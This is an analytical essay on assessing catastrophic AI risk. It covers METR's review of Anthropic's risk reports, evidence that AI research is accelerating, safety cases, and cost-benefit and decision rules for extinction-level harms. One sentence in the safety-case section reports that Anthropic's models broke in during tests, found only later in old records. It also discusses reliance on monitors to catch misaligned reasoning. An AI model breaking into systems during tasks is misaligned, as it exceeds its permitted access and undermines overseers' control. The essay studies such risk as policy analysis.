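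METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer choices. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 45% would both answer "no" to a question with a 50% cut-off. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which is a careless mistake in a report about catastrophe, though by itself it hardly matters. If none of 15 randomly chosen employees answers "yes", up to 18% of the staff could still disagree, compared with 17% if none of 16 does.

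METR's more important objection was that AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaces any researcher. The survey supported this, since the median respondent thought the model doubled their productivity. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because there were no reports of the model automating a field of research. So the rating was probably right, but Anthropic's argument alone gave readers poor grounds for believing it.

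The review also led to corrections. METR (2026) published one assessment of the original text and another of the revision it expected from Anthropic, so readers can see what the company changed after criticism. METR did the same when it reviewed a separate sabotage report for the same model.

### How quickly the assessment aged

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up, which is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress. The company describes this as an early warning of a far more extreme danger, a year in which progress equals what developers would get from multiplying their computing power by a thousand to ten billion.

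In February, its best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady, though it had little confidence in this. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. The resulting report, published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

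METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. For a doubling, the speed-up due to AI would then be about 1.8, slightly below the threshold, though the true value could plausibly be on either side. Based on the report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

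The estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR gave little weight to the employees who said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. One person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

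Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The risk of speeding up competitors is a serious reason to redact, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it does receive model access from the companies it evaluates.

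On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because the threshold applies to an expected speed-up as well as an observed one. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the safeguards take months to build. Anthropic had planned to have much stronger security and complete monitoring of its AI development, among other safeguards, by this point, but thezvi judged in August that the company was not close to having all of them.

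The February rating was thus out of date within nine months, and the evidence behind it may already have been out of date when the rating was published. According to METR's figures, the acceleration began around October 2025, but in February there were still too few new models to show it clearly. Other measures changed just as fast. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude led, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

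The August report covered events up to 15 July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October. A six-month-old assessment also misses more when progress is faster. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every seven months, it grows 1.8-fold in six months. At twice that pace, it grows 3.3-fold.

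An assessor should therefore set a date for the next report and also write down which observations would cancel the current rating, such as a new internal model, a jump in the index or a failed safeguard. In February, Anthropic said only that its reports would have to become more comprehensive if it grew less confident that its models could not automate research.

### Safety cases

An assessor can state those conditions more easily with a safety case, which lays out the reasoning claim by claim. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

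Anthropic's August argument about misaligned models has much of this form. For each kind of misaligned behaviour,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic supports the terms with a series of qualitative claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be good at reasoning or acting harmfully without leaving signs that its monitors would catch. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim failed, many of the others would too.

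The formula that Ord and colleagues used for mistaken reasoning shows how much that matters. If Anthropic were 95% sure of the first claim, and the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 if it is true and 1 in 100 if it is false (all invented figures), the total would be

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000, and about 98% of that comes from the possibility that the first claim is wrong. A safety case and a numerical estimate need each other here. The argument shows which numbers matter, and the numbers show which parts of the argument do.

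Thezvi finds a mistake in Anthropic's risk ratings that is visible even without numbers. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" for overall misalignment risk, but in one of them it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic eventually settled on "low" overall. Thezvi also doubts the company's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour, because it found three break-ins by its models during tests only when it searched old records after OpenAI's incident.

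Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the engineers had missed the fire hazard because they assumed from the start that a plane that had flown for decades was safe. A developer that has already planned a release date may also be tempted to assume from the start that its AI system is safe.

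### Do company frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize the approach as a whole. They wrote the paper for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but they speak only for themselves. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for assigning probabilities.

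Collman and colleagues argue that the companies guard against the dangers they have identified and treat the rest as small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough, but it promised to show that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues respond that a poorly understood danger should be given a wide estimate rather than left out. They also object that the companies treat a model's test result as the most it can do.

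Collman and colleagues expect companies to object that critics would attack any number they published. They think this criticism is largely the reason to publish one. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop.

Koessler and colleagues offer a better reply, although they wrote before this critique and also want companies to set risk thresholds. If risk estimates are too unreliable, a company that must stop when its estimate reaches a set level will be under pressure to produce a lower one, as the Space Shuttle's managers did when they estimated 1 in 100,000. A capability threshold is cruder, but outsiders can repeat a capability test more easily than a risk estimate. On this view, companies may leave probabilities out of their frameworks because they doubt anyone can calculate them reliably.

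The reply is a good argument against basing release decisions automatically on a risk estimate. But a company should still state how much risk it would tolerate, because choosing a limit requires no measurement. Britain's nuclear limits would mean the same thing even if every estimate of reactor risk were wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues themselves want companies to define such limits now, but to use them only as one consideration among several.

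Some of the critique is out of date. Anthropic now rates absolute as well as marginal risk, publishes a few probabilities, lets METR criticise its reasoning, and claims that its work passes a cost-benefit test. Collman and colleagues are themselves confident that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and they think nobody needs a formal assessment to see this. But their main demand is still reasonable. If Anthropic had attached even a rough range to "very low" in February and to "low" in August, readers could tell whether its estimate of the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

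## Weighing costs against benefits

A limit on risk doesn't account for the benefits of accepting that risk. A model that helps to cure a disease and one that writes slightly better advertisements would face the same limit if they were equally dangerous. Cost-benefit analysis can justify approving the first model and rejecting the second. It works well for some AI harms, but it gives no usable result when one possible harm is the death of everyone.

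### A filter that pays for itself

A regulator starts with the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the new rule, including what criminals could do with other companies' models. The regulator then lists the alternatives and compares them with the baseline and with each other.

In the hypothetical ransomware case, multiplying the number of attacks by their chances of success gave $340 million of added harm a year. Suppose the model also brings its users $2 billion a year in benefits. One filter costs $100 million a year and prevents half the harm. A stricter filter costs $180 million and prevents 80% of the harm, but also blocks legitimate work worth $60 million.

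| Option (millions of dollars a year) | Benefits | Harm | Cost of filter | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without a filter | 2,000 | 340 | 0 | 1,660 |
| Release with the first filter | 2,000 | 170 | 100 | 1,730 |
| Release with the stricter filter | 1,940 | 68 | 180 | 1,692 |

The first filter costs $100 million and prevents $170 million of harm, so it is worth buying. Moving from it to the stricter filter costs another $140 million, including the lost work, but prevents only another $102 million of harm. An analyst who compared the stricter filter only with having no filter would still approve it, because its total benefits exceed its total costs.

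Break-even analysis does the same calculation in reverse, solving for the value of the most doubtful number at which costs and benefits balance. A $100 million filter that prevents half of the harm breaks even if the harm is $200 million a year. The experts' ranges in the ransomware case ran from no added harm to more than $1 billion, so nobody can defend an estimate of exactly $340 million. The analyst only has to defend the claim that the harm exceeds $200 million, which a year or two of insurance claims would help to test.

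Ransomware losses are already in dollars, but regulators have to convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of avoiding one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Economists infer such figures from evidence such as the extra pay in dangerous jobs or what people spend on safety equipment.

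The value assigned to a life can decide whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) describes US agencies using lower and higher values, and the choice affected this result for some of their rules.

### Which US guidance is in force

US agencies do these calculations under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that reviews major regulations. OMB issued the circular in September 2003 and heavily revised it in November 2023. In an executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump told OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, and that version is still in force in late 2026.

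The two versions differ most visibly in discounting, which reduces the value of a cost or benefit the further in the future it lies. Under the 2003 version, agencies use rates of 3% and 7% a year, and may add a calculation with a lower rate when the effects fall on later generations. The National Law Review's *OIRA Intends Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis* gives the 2023 rates as 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects about 140 years away. Avoiding a billion dollars of harm a century from now is worth $138 million today at a constant 2%, $52 million at 3% and $1.2 million at 7%. The rate matters much less for harms that AI might cause within ten years, which keep at least half their value even at 7%.

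Federal guidance may be internally inconsistent. Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that when OMB returned to its 2003 rules for regulations, it had not yet withdrawn a similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, its guidance on federal spending. An agency funding AI safety research could then have valued the same distant benefit quite differently from an agency requiring companies to do that research.

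The version in force has no specific guidance on catastrophic or existential risk, so agencies must rely on its general rules for uncertainty. Under these rules, they state probabilities where the evidence allows, present separate scenarios where it does not, and use break-even analysis for effects they cannot quantify. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed adding an explicit discussion of such risks. At that time, no public assessment of a US regulation had tried to calculate the value of reducing pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI. During the revision, the research institute LawAI (2023) asked OMB to make clear that agencies should treat potential catastrophes as important even when they are very unlikely.

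OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) gave a catastrophic event as an example of when to use break-even analysis. If analysts can estimate the damage from a disaster but not how much a rule would change its probability, they can calculate how large that change would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. The example was withdrawn with the rest of the 2023 version, but agencies can still do the calculation because the older version also includes break-even analysis.

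Circular A-4 covers only regulations that agencies write, so it does not bind a company deciding whether to release a model. It would matter if an agency proposed a licensing rule for frontier AI. The agency would have to show what the rule would achieve, and the costs to developers would be much easier to put in dollars than the disasters it might prevent.

Something similar has already happened with air pollution. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the illness and death that its air pollution limits prevent, starting with a rule on gas turbines. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports the agency's explanation that the old figures suggested more certainty than it had. The article argues that critics exaggerate the legal effect, because Congress told the EPA to set air pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the value of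 better health. The EPA may be right about the false certainty, but if an agency gives costs in dollars and benefits only in tons of pollution, readers may treat the benefits as zero. It could instead publish a wide range, or how much the benefits would have to be worth to equal the costs.

### When the harm is everyone's death

The filters in the table reduce ransomware. Suppose the same model also adds some tiny chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the US economy produces in a year. With the first filter, the release is worth $1.73 billion a year, so the probability at which the gain disappears is

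$1.73 billion / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.0000005

or about 1 in 2 million a year. For each American, this amounts to a gain of about $5 a year in return for an extra 1 in 2 million chance of dying. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 should be indifferent.

No available method can show whether the true figure is above or below 1 in 2 million. By the rule for clean tests, it would take about six million years without an extinction to show that it was below. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament don't settle the question either, because they cover all AI systems together and nobody has a basis for saying whether this one release accounts for a hundredth of the danger or a thousandth. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year and the AI experts' 3% to about 1 in 2,600. If the release accounts for a hundredth of that,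 the superforecasters' figure is just under the break-even point and the experts' figure is more than seven times the break-even point. If it accounts for a thousandth, both are below.

Even a convincing argument that extinction is impossible would not settle whether the benefits outweigh the risk, because the argument could be wrong. In the earlier example, a 0.1% chance of such an error left a risk of about one in a million, twice the break-even figure.

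The answer also depends on whom the analyst counts. The 2003 guidance directs agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents, while the 2023 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes it, included recommendations for taking a global view. With all 8.2 billion people counted at $10 million each, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 47 million. (Analysts often use lower values for poorer countries, because people there can pay less for safety, which would raise the figure again.)

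Phillips-Robins thinks agencies should still do the calculation, but when the result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, they should also publish a rigorous argument in words so that nobody relies on the numbers alone. *Incorporating Catastrophic Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* recommends borrowing a structure from environmental impact statements for discussing crucial outcomes that remain uncertain. Although either proposal would make a release decision easier to criticise, neither would narrow the range of probabilities that makes the calculation fail here.

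### Growth against the risk of extinction

The $2 billion may also be far too small, because advanced AI could make everyone much richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, examines this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of the model, people's consumption grows at a rate g for as long as society uses AI, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. Society can stop for good after T years, which ends both the growth and the danger. It chooses T to maximise

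e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

The first part is the chance of surviving T years. The second, u(c), is the wellbeing that people get from consumption c, which starts at 1. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v(c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Charles Jones derives it from the value of a statistical life. If someone with 40 years left has a life valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000 on average, about six times what a typical American consumes in a year. So v starts at 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

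With growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing if γ is 1, and half as much as the previous doubling if γ is 2.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
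|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

All three values of γ fall within the range economists use for ordinary questions about saving and insurance, where the choice seldom matters this much. In this model, it determines whether a society should accept a one in three chance of extinction or stop using the AI within five years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is, because v starts above the new cut-off of 5.

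When γ is above 1, wellbeing also has an upper limit. At γ = 2, people today already have six sevenths of the maximum wellbeing that consumption could give them, so they should refuse a one-off extinction risk above 1 in 7, even in exchange for unlimited wealth.

People would accept much larger risks if AI also helped them live longer. Suppose it halved the yearly chance of dying from other causes, from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted the future at 1% a year. The value of the rest of a person's life would rise by a third, and they would gain on balance from accepting any one-off risk of extinction below 25%. The calculation would then weigh possible deaths from AI against the deaths it could prevent, as well as against money. A 60-year-old with a disease that only future AI could cure has a strong reason to want development to go ahead.

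The model clarifies the disagreement about AI but does not settle it. Growth of 10% and a risk of 1% are assumptions, and nobody can estimate the true risk. The model also treats the danger as something people can only accept or avoid, although they can spend money to reduce it.

### How much to spend on prevention

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones compares AI risk with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spending a few percent of output on AI risk could therefore be reasonable, if the spending reduces the risk effectively.

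The model includes that condition. A simplified form is

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

where x is spending per person, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α measures how effective each dollar is. Society should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of safety.

Suppose the risk is 1% over the next ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and every $5,000 spent per person halves what is left of the removable part. The best amount to spend is then about $14,000 per person, or $1,400 a year (about 1.6% of national output), which lowers the risk to 0.57%. If the money is only a tenth as effective, so each halving takes $50,000 per person, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar buys only 69 cents' worth of safety.

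Charles Jones tried many combinations of values and found that most justified spending at least 1% of output a year on AI safety, or about $300 billion for the United States, even if people cared only about themselves. He drew the values from assumed ranges, so the result does not show that there are useful ways to spend $300 billion. Researchers could learn more about whether there are by funding safety work on a smaller scale and checking what it achieves.

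Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They estimate that a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans at risk, that reduction would save 330,000 lives on average, at about $1.2 million each. US agencies routinely require precautions that cost several times as much per life saved.

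Shulman and Thornley's calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born. Many advocates of preventing extinction rely on longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of present actions matter most morally. Shulman and Thornley think that voters already accept cost-benefit analysis, but that most would reject the sacrifices demanded by a government acting fully on longtermism. They would have the government spend only a modest extra amount on humanity's long-term prospects.

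The weakest part of the argument is again the estimate of what the spending would achieve, because the reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. At $10 million a life, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.012 points, so Shulman and Thornley could have overestimated its effect eightfold and still be right about the policy. For AI alone, the superforecasters' figure works out to a chance of extinction of about 0.05% per decade, and the programme would have to remove a quarter of that risk to pay for itself. On the AI experts' figure, it would have to remove about 3% of the risk. The measures against pandemics are easier to defend because they would also prevent many deaths in disasters well short of extinction.

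### What the value of a life leaves out

Cost-benefit analysis approves a project if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid. For AI, the gains go first to developers, their investors and their customers, while an extinction risk falls on everyone, including people in countries that had no say in the release. Governments can tax the winners from most projects and pay the losers. After an extinction there would be nobody to pay, so any compensation would have to come beforehand, in return for bearing the risk. The $5 a year in the example is an average, and many people would receive nothing.

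People not yet born cannot pay for their own safety, so the value of a statistical life leaves them out. An analyst can value them separately, but must then estimate how many there would be and decide whether preventing a life from beginning is a loss, which philosophers dispute. Counting one future generation as large as the present one, at the same value and without discounting, halves the acceptable risk. At a discount rate of 7%, a generation living a century from now would hardly change the result.

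A value that economists derive from small risks may also not apply to extinction. Willingness to pay does not rise in proportion to the risk. Few people have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death, and many would not accept certain death for any sum. This is less of a problem when the risk is small, because whether to pay $5 to avoid a 1 in 2 million chance of death is an ordinary decision, and decisions about road safety involve similar risks.

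Decisions such as buying a safer car do not measure how much worse it is to die along with everyone else, because the buyer expects their children, friends and country to go on even if they die in a crash. Researchers could survey people about what they would pay to prevent extinction, but the answers would be hard to interpret, since most people have never had to think about it. A figure of $10 million a life is therefore easier to defend as a minimum than as the full value.

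### Anthropic's societal cost-benefit test

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its AI development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that the risks from its models were low and that staying at the frontier allowed it to do good that it could not do otherwise.

The company listed three kinds of benefit. The first is directing AI towards especially useful work. For example, the company gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had in the previous 28 days used its tools for connecting Claude to scientific literature. The second is making safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy. The third is informing governments and the public about what AI can do and how dangerous it is.

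Anthropic counted only benefits beyond those of the industry. That is a sensible baseline for one company, for the same reason that it is sensible for marginal risk. But the company did not put a monetary value on any of the benefits, and some are smaller than they appear. A discount is partly a transfer, because Anthropic gives up what the nonprofit saves. Society gains only from the extra work that the lower price makes possible. The number of scientists is weak evidence of the benefit without an estimate of what they would have achieved with other tools.

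By competing at the frontier, Anthropic may speed up the whole AI industry, for example when other developers train their models on Claude's outputs. This effect may matter more than any other, but Anthropic left it out of the costs. The company called such effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and treated them as a caveat to its conclusion. It is also uncertain whether acceleration would raise or lower risk. The report suggests that developing highly advanced AI before computer hardware becomes extremely plentiful could be safer, because abundant hardware could make later progress even faster. If acceleration raised or lowered the annual chance of extinction by as little as 1 in 2 million, the method used above would count that as a cost or benefit of $1.7 billion a year to Americans alone.

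Anthropic also tested its record against only one alternative, no longer being a frontier company. It did not consider the options in between, such as releasing models more slowly, withdrawing one of them or paying for stricter filters. In the ransomware example, the stricter filter passed a test of this kind and was still the wrong choice.

In February, Anthropic expected its account of the benefits to matter more to its argument if the risks rose, and said it might then discuss the benefits in more detail. By August, several of its risk ratings had risen. The increase weakens the first of the two reasons for the February conclusion, so the conclusion now depends more on the second, but the increase does not show that the costs now exceed the benefits.

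Anthropic could start with break-even analysis. Its August figures for new biological weapons, combined with damage of $160 trillion, implied an expected loss of $800 million to $320 billion a year from all sources. If Anthropic's models raise that expected loss by 1%, their benefits would have to exceed $8 million to $3.2 billion a year to outweigh the increase from this one threat. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which threats to prioritise, so it could publish such a range with its own figures in place of the invented 1%.

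## Deciding when probabilities cannot be estimated

Break-even analysis settles a decision only if people can agree on whether the true probability is above or below the break-even point, and for extinction they cannot. A developer with a finished model still has to decide what to do with it. Economists faced the same problem with climate change and argued about whether cost-benefit analysis still worked.

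### Why the rarest outcomes can take over

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a reason to distrust calculations that rely on a best guess. Weitzman, a Harvard economist, called the result the "dismal theorem". It applies to any disaster with no clear upper limit, and he listed "runaway computer systems" among the other candidates. The argument has four steps:

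1. *Nobody knows how widely outcomes vary.* An analyst wants to predict how much people will have to live on in the distant future. A limited number of past observations gives a fair idea of the usual outcome but a poor one of the extremes.
2. *This ignorance makes extremes more likely.* Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation. The chance of a result more than five standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst must estimate the spread from ten observations, the bell curve gives way to a wider one, Student's t, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2,700.
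3. *The chance shrinks more slowly than the harm grows.* Far from the average, the wider curve falls off slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail. The harm rises steeply, because losing half of very little hurts much more than losing half of plenty.
4. *The total never settles.* The analyst multiplies each harm by its chance and adds up the results. Ever worse outcomes keep adding more to the sum, so the expected loss has no finite value.

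Weitzman proved this only for the amount people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. More data does not help, because the tail stays fat after any finite number of observations.

### When the theorem fails

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) reduces the fourth step to a comparison of how fast disasters become less likely and how fast they become worse. His examples can be read as a series of disasters, each of which leaves people with half as much as the one before. In one example, each disaster is about 5.7 times less likely than the last and 2.8 times as bad, so it adds half as much to the expected loss and the total is finite. In another, each is 4 times less likely and 5.7 times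 as bad, so it adds 1.4 times as much as the last and the total grows without limit.

The theorem thus needs two strong assumptions. The first is that harm grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Nordhaus points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. The second is a sufficiently fat tail. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that people would have to be about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumed for the theorem to hold. This output data is weaker evidence for AI, because those countries had wars and depressions while the rest of the world carried on, so their history is a poor guide to a disaster that hits everyone.

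Nordhaus also notes that the theorem does not model a choice between policies. If no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes are equally bad under every policy and do not affect which one is best.

Weitzman had answered the first version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. But if an analyst removes the infinity, for instance by limiting how bad things can get, the result is a large number that depends on where the limit is. In Weitzman's example, people face a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If they value survival at 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, they should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. At 100 times, the same formula gives 33%. Weitzman thought nobody could hope to know the right multiple to better than a factor of ten.

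Nordhaus's reply does not remove this sensitivity, and he accepts that rare outcomes can matter a great deal even when the total is finite. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes that climate scientists call "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5% or less. The published version of Nordhaus's reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

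An analyst can check each case using a procedure that Nordhaus illustrates with earthquakes. A city first decides how far from a fault people may build, considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century. It then repeats the analysis with the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year one and so on. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, the city can ignore even rarer earthquakes. The release decision in the previous section would change under this check, because adding a one in a million chance of extinction turns its large gain into a loss.

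The opposite mistake is to let any invented probability of an enormous harm settle the decision. Phillips-Robins suggests that the larger the claimed effect of a policy, the less an analyst should trust the estimate. A claim that a programme will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim of billions often indicates an error in the analysis. This is a sensible starting point, though good evidence can justify trusting a large estimate.

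Sometimes the sensitivity doesn't change the choice. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) surveys later work on the theorem, including a model of how much society should pay to prevent all warming. If the worst case leaves people with 0.5% of what they have now, society should pay 10% of its consumption each year, and if it leaves them with a ten-millionth, 99%. But one estimate puts the cost of an economy without carbon emissions at 7.4% of output, so both answers lead to the same policy.

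### One release decision under four rules

Suppose a developer can release a model now, wait and test it, or never release it. Waiting causes a small loss because customers get the model later, but testing lets the developer prevent nine tenths of the harm if the model is dangerous. The payoffs are invented. The last column gives each option's largest regret, which is the most it can fall short of the best choice for the actual situation.

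| Option | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait and test | 8 | −100 | 100 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected values are

release now = 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

wait and test = 8(1 − p) − 100p = 8 − 108p

never release = 0

Releasing the model now has the highest expected value if p is below about 0.2%. Waiting is best if p is between about 0.2% and about 7.4%, and never releasing it is best if p is higher.

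Two older decision rules don't require probabilities. Under maximin, which many people associate with the philosopher John Rawls, the developer picks the option with the least bad worst case. Under minimax regret, it picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. In this case, the developer would never release under either rule.

Maximin ignores the benefits, so the developer would have to give up the model even if it were worth a million when safe. Minimax regret takes the benefits into account. If releasing a safe model were worth 200 and waiting were worth 198, never releasing would have a maximum regret of 200, and the developer would wait instead.

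Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, which is that adding an option nobody following the rule would choose can change the choice among the others. If a reckless fourth option, worth 150 if the model is safe and −5,000 if it is dangerous, were added to the original table, the largest regret from never releasing would rise to 150 and the largest from waiting to 142. The developer should then wait, although the payoffs from waiting and never releasing are the same as before.

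In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) surveys more flexible rules for government agencies. He finds no consensus on which is best, but sees particular advantages in one called α-maxmin. The decision-maker takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best plausible cases, with a weight of α on the worst. With equal weights, releasing scores −495, waiting −46 and never releasing 0. The developer would wait only if it put less than 7.4% of the weight on the worst case.

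That is the same 7.4% as before, because with only two outcomes α takes the place of p in the formula. But a probability is a claim about the model, while α measures how cautious the decision-maker wants to be. Farber likes the rule because it puts that judgment before elected or appointed officials, in public view, instead of leaving it inside a technical model.

There is also a case for leaning towards caution when the odds are unknown. In a classic experiment, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that is half red and half blue, or from one with an unknown mix. Most prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on, which is inconsistent if they are only comparing probabilities. Farber thinks the preference can be reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation give completely different answers, the analyst probably does not understand the situation,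 and the truth may not resemble either answer.

### How much precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the general precautionary principle, nevertheless supports a version for catastrophes. Farber describes three forms of it, and each leads to a different reading of the release table:

- Regulators should at least consider very unlikely catastrophes. The developer must include the "dangerous" column, but may still release the model.
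- They should buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, with its size depending on the price. Waiting costs 2 if the model is safe and saves 900 if it is not, so it looks like a good purchase.
- In some cases, they should identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. The developer never releases the model.

Phillips-Robins objects that strict precaution would forbid almost everything. Suppose a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of people. Under maximin, the regulator must reject it. Often, acting and not acting also both risk catastrophe. Research on new viruses might start a pandemic or help to stop one, and AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity.

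The table hides this problem by giving never releasing a value of zero, which assumes that inaction does no harm. If the model would have found a vaccine in time for the next pandemic, the true figure could be far below zero. If another company might release an equally dangerous model while the developer waits, the worst case is −1,000 whatever the developer does, and maximin gives no guidance.

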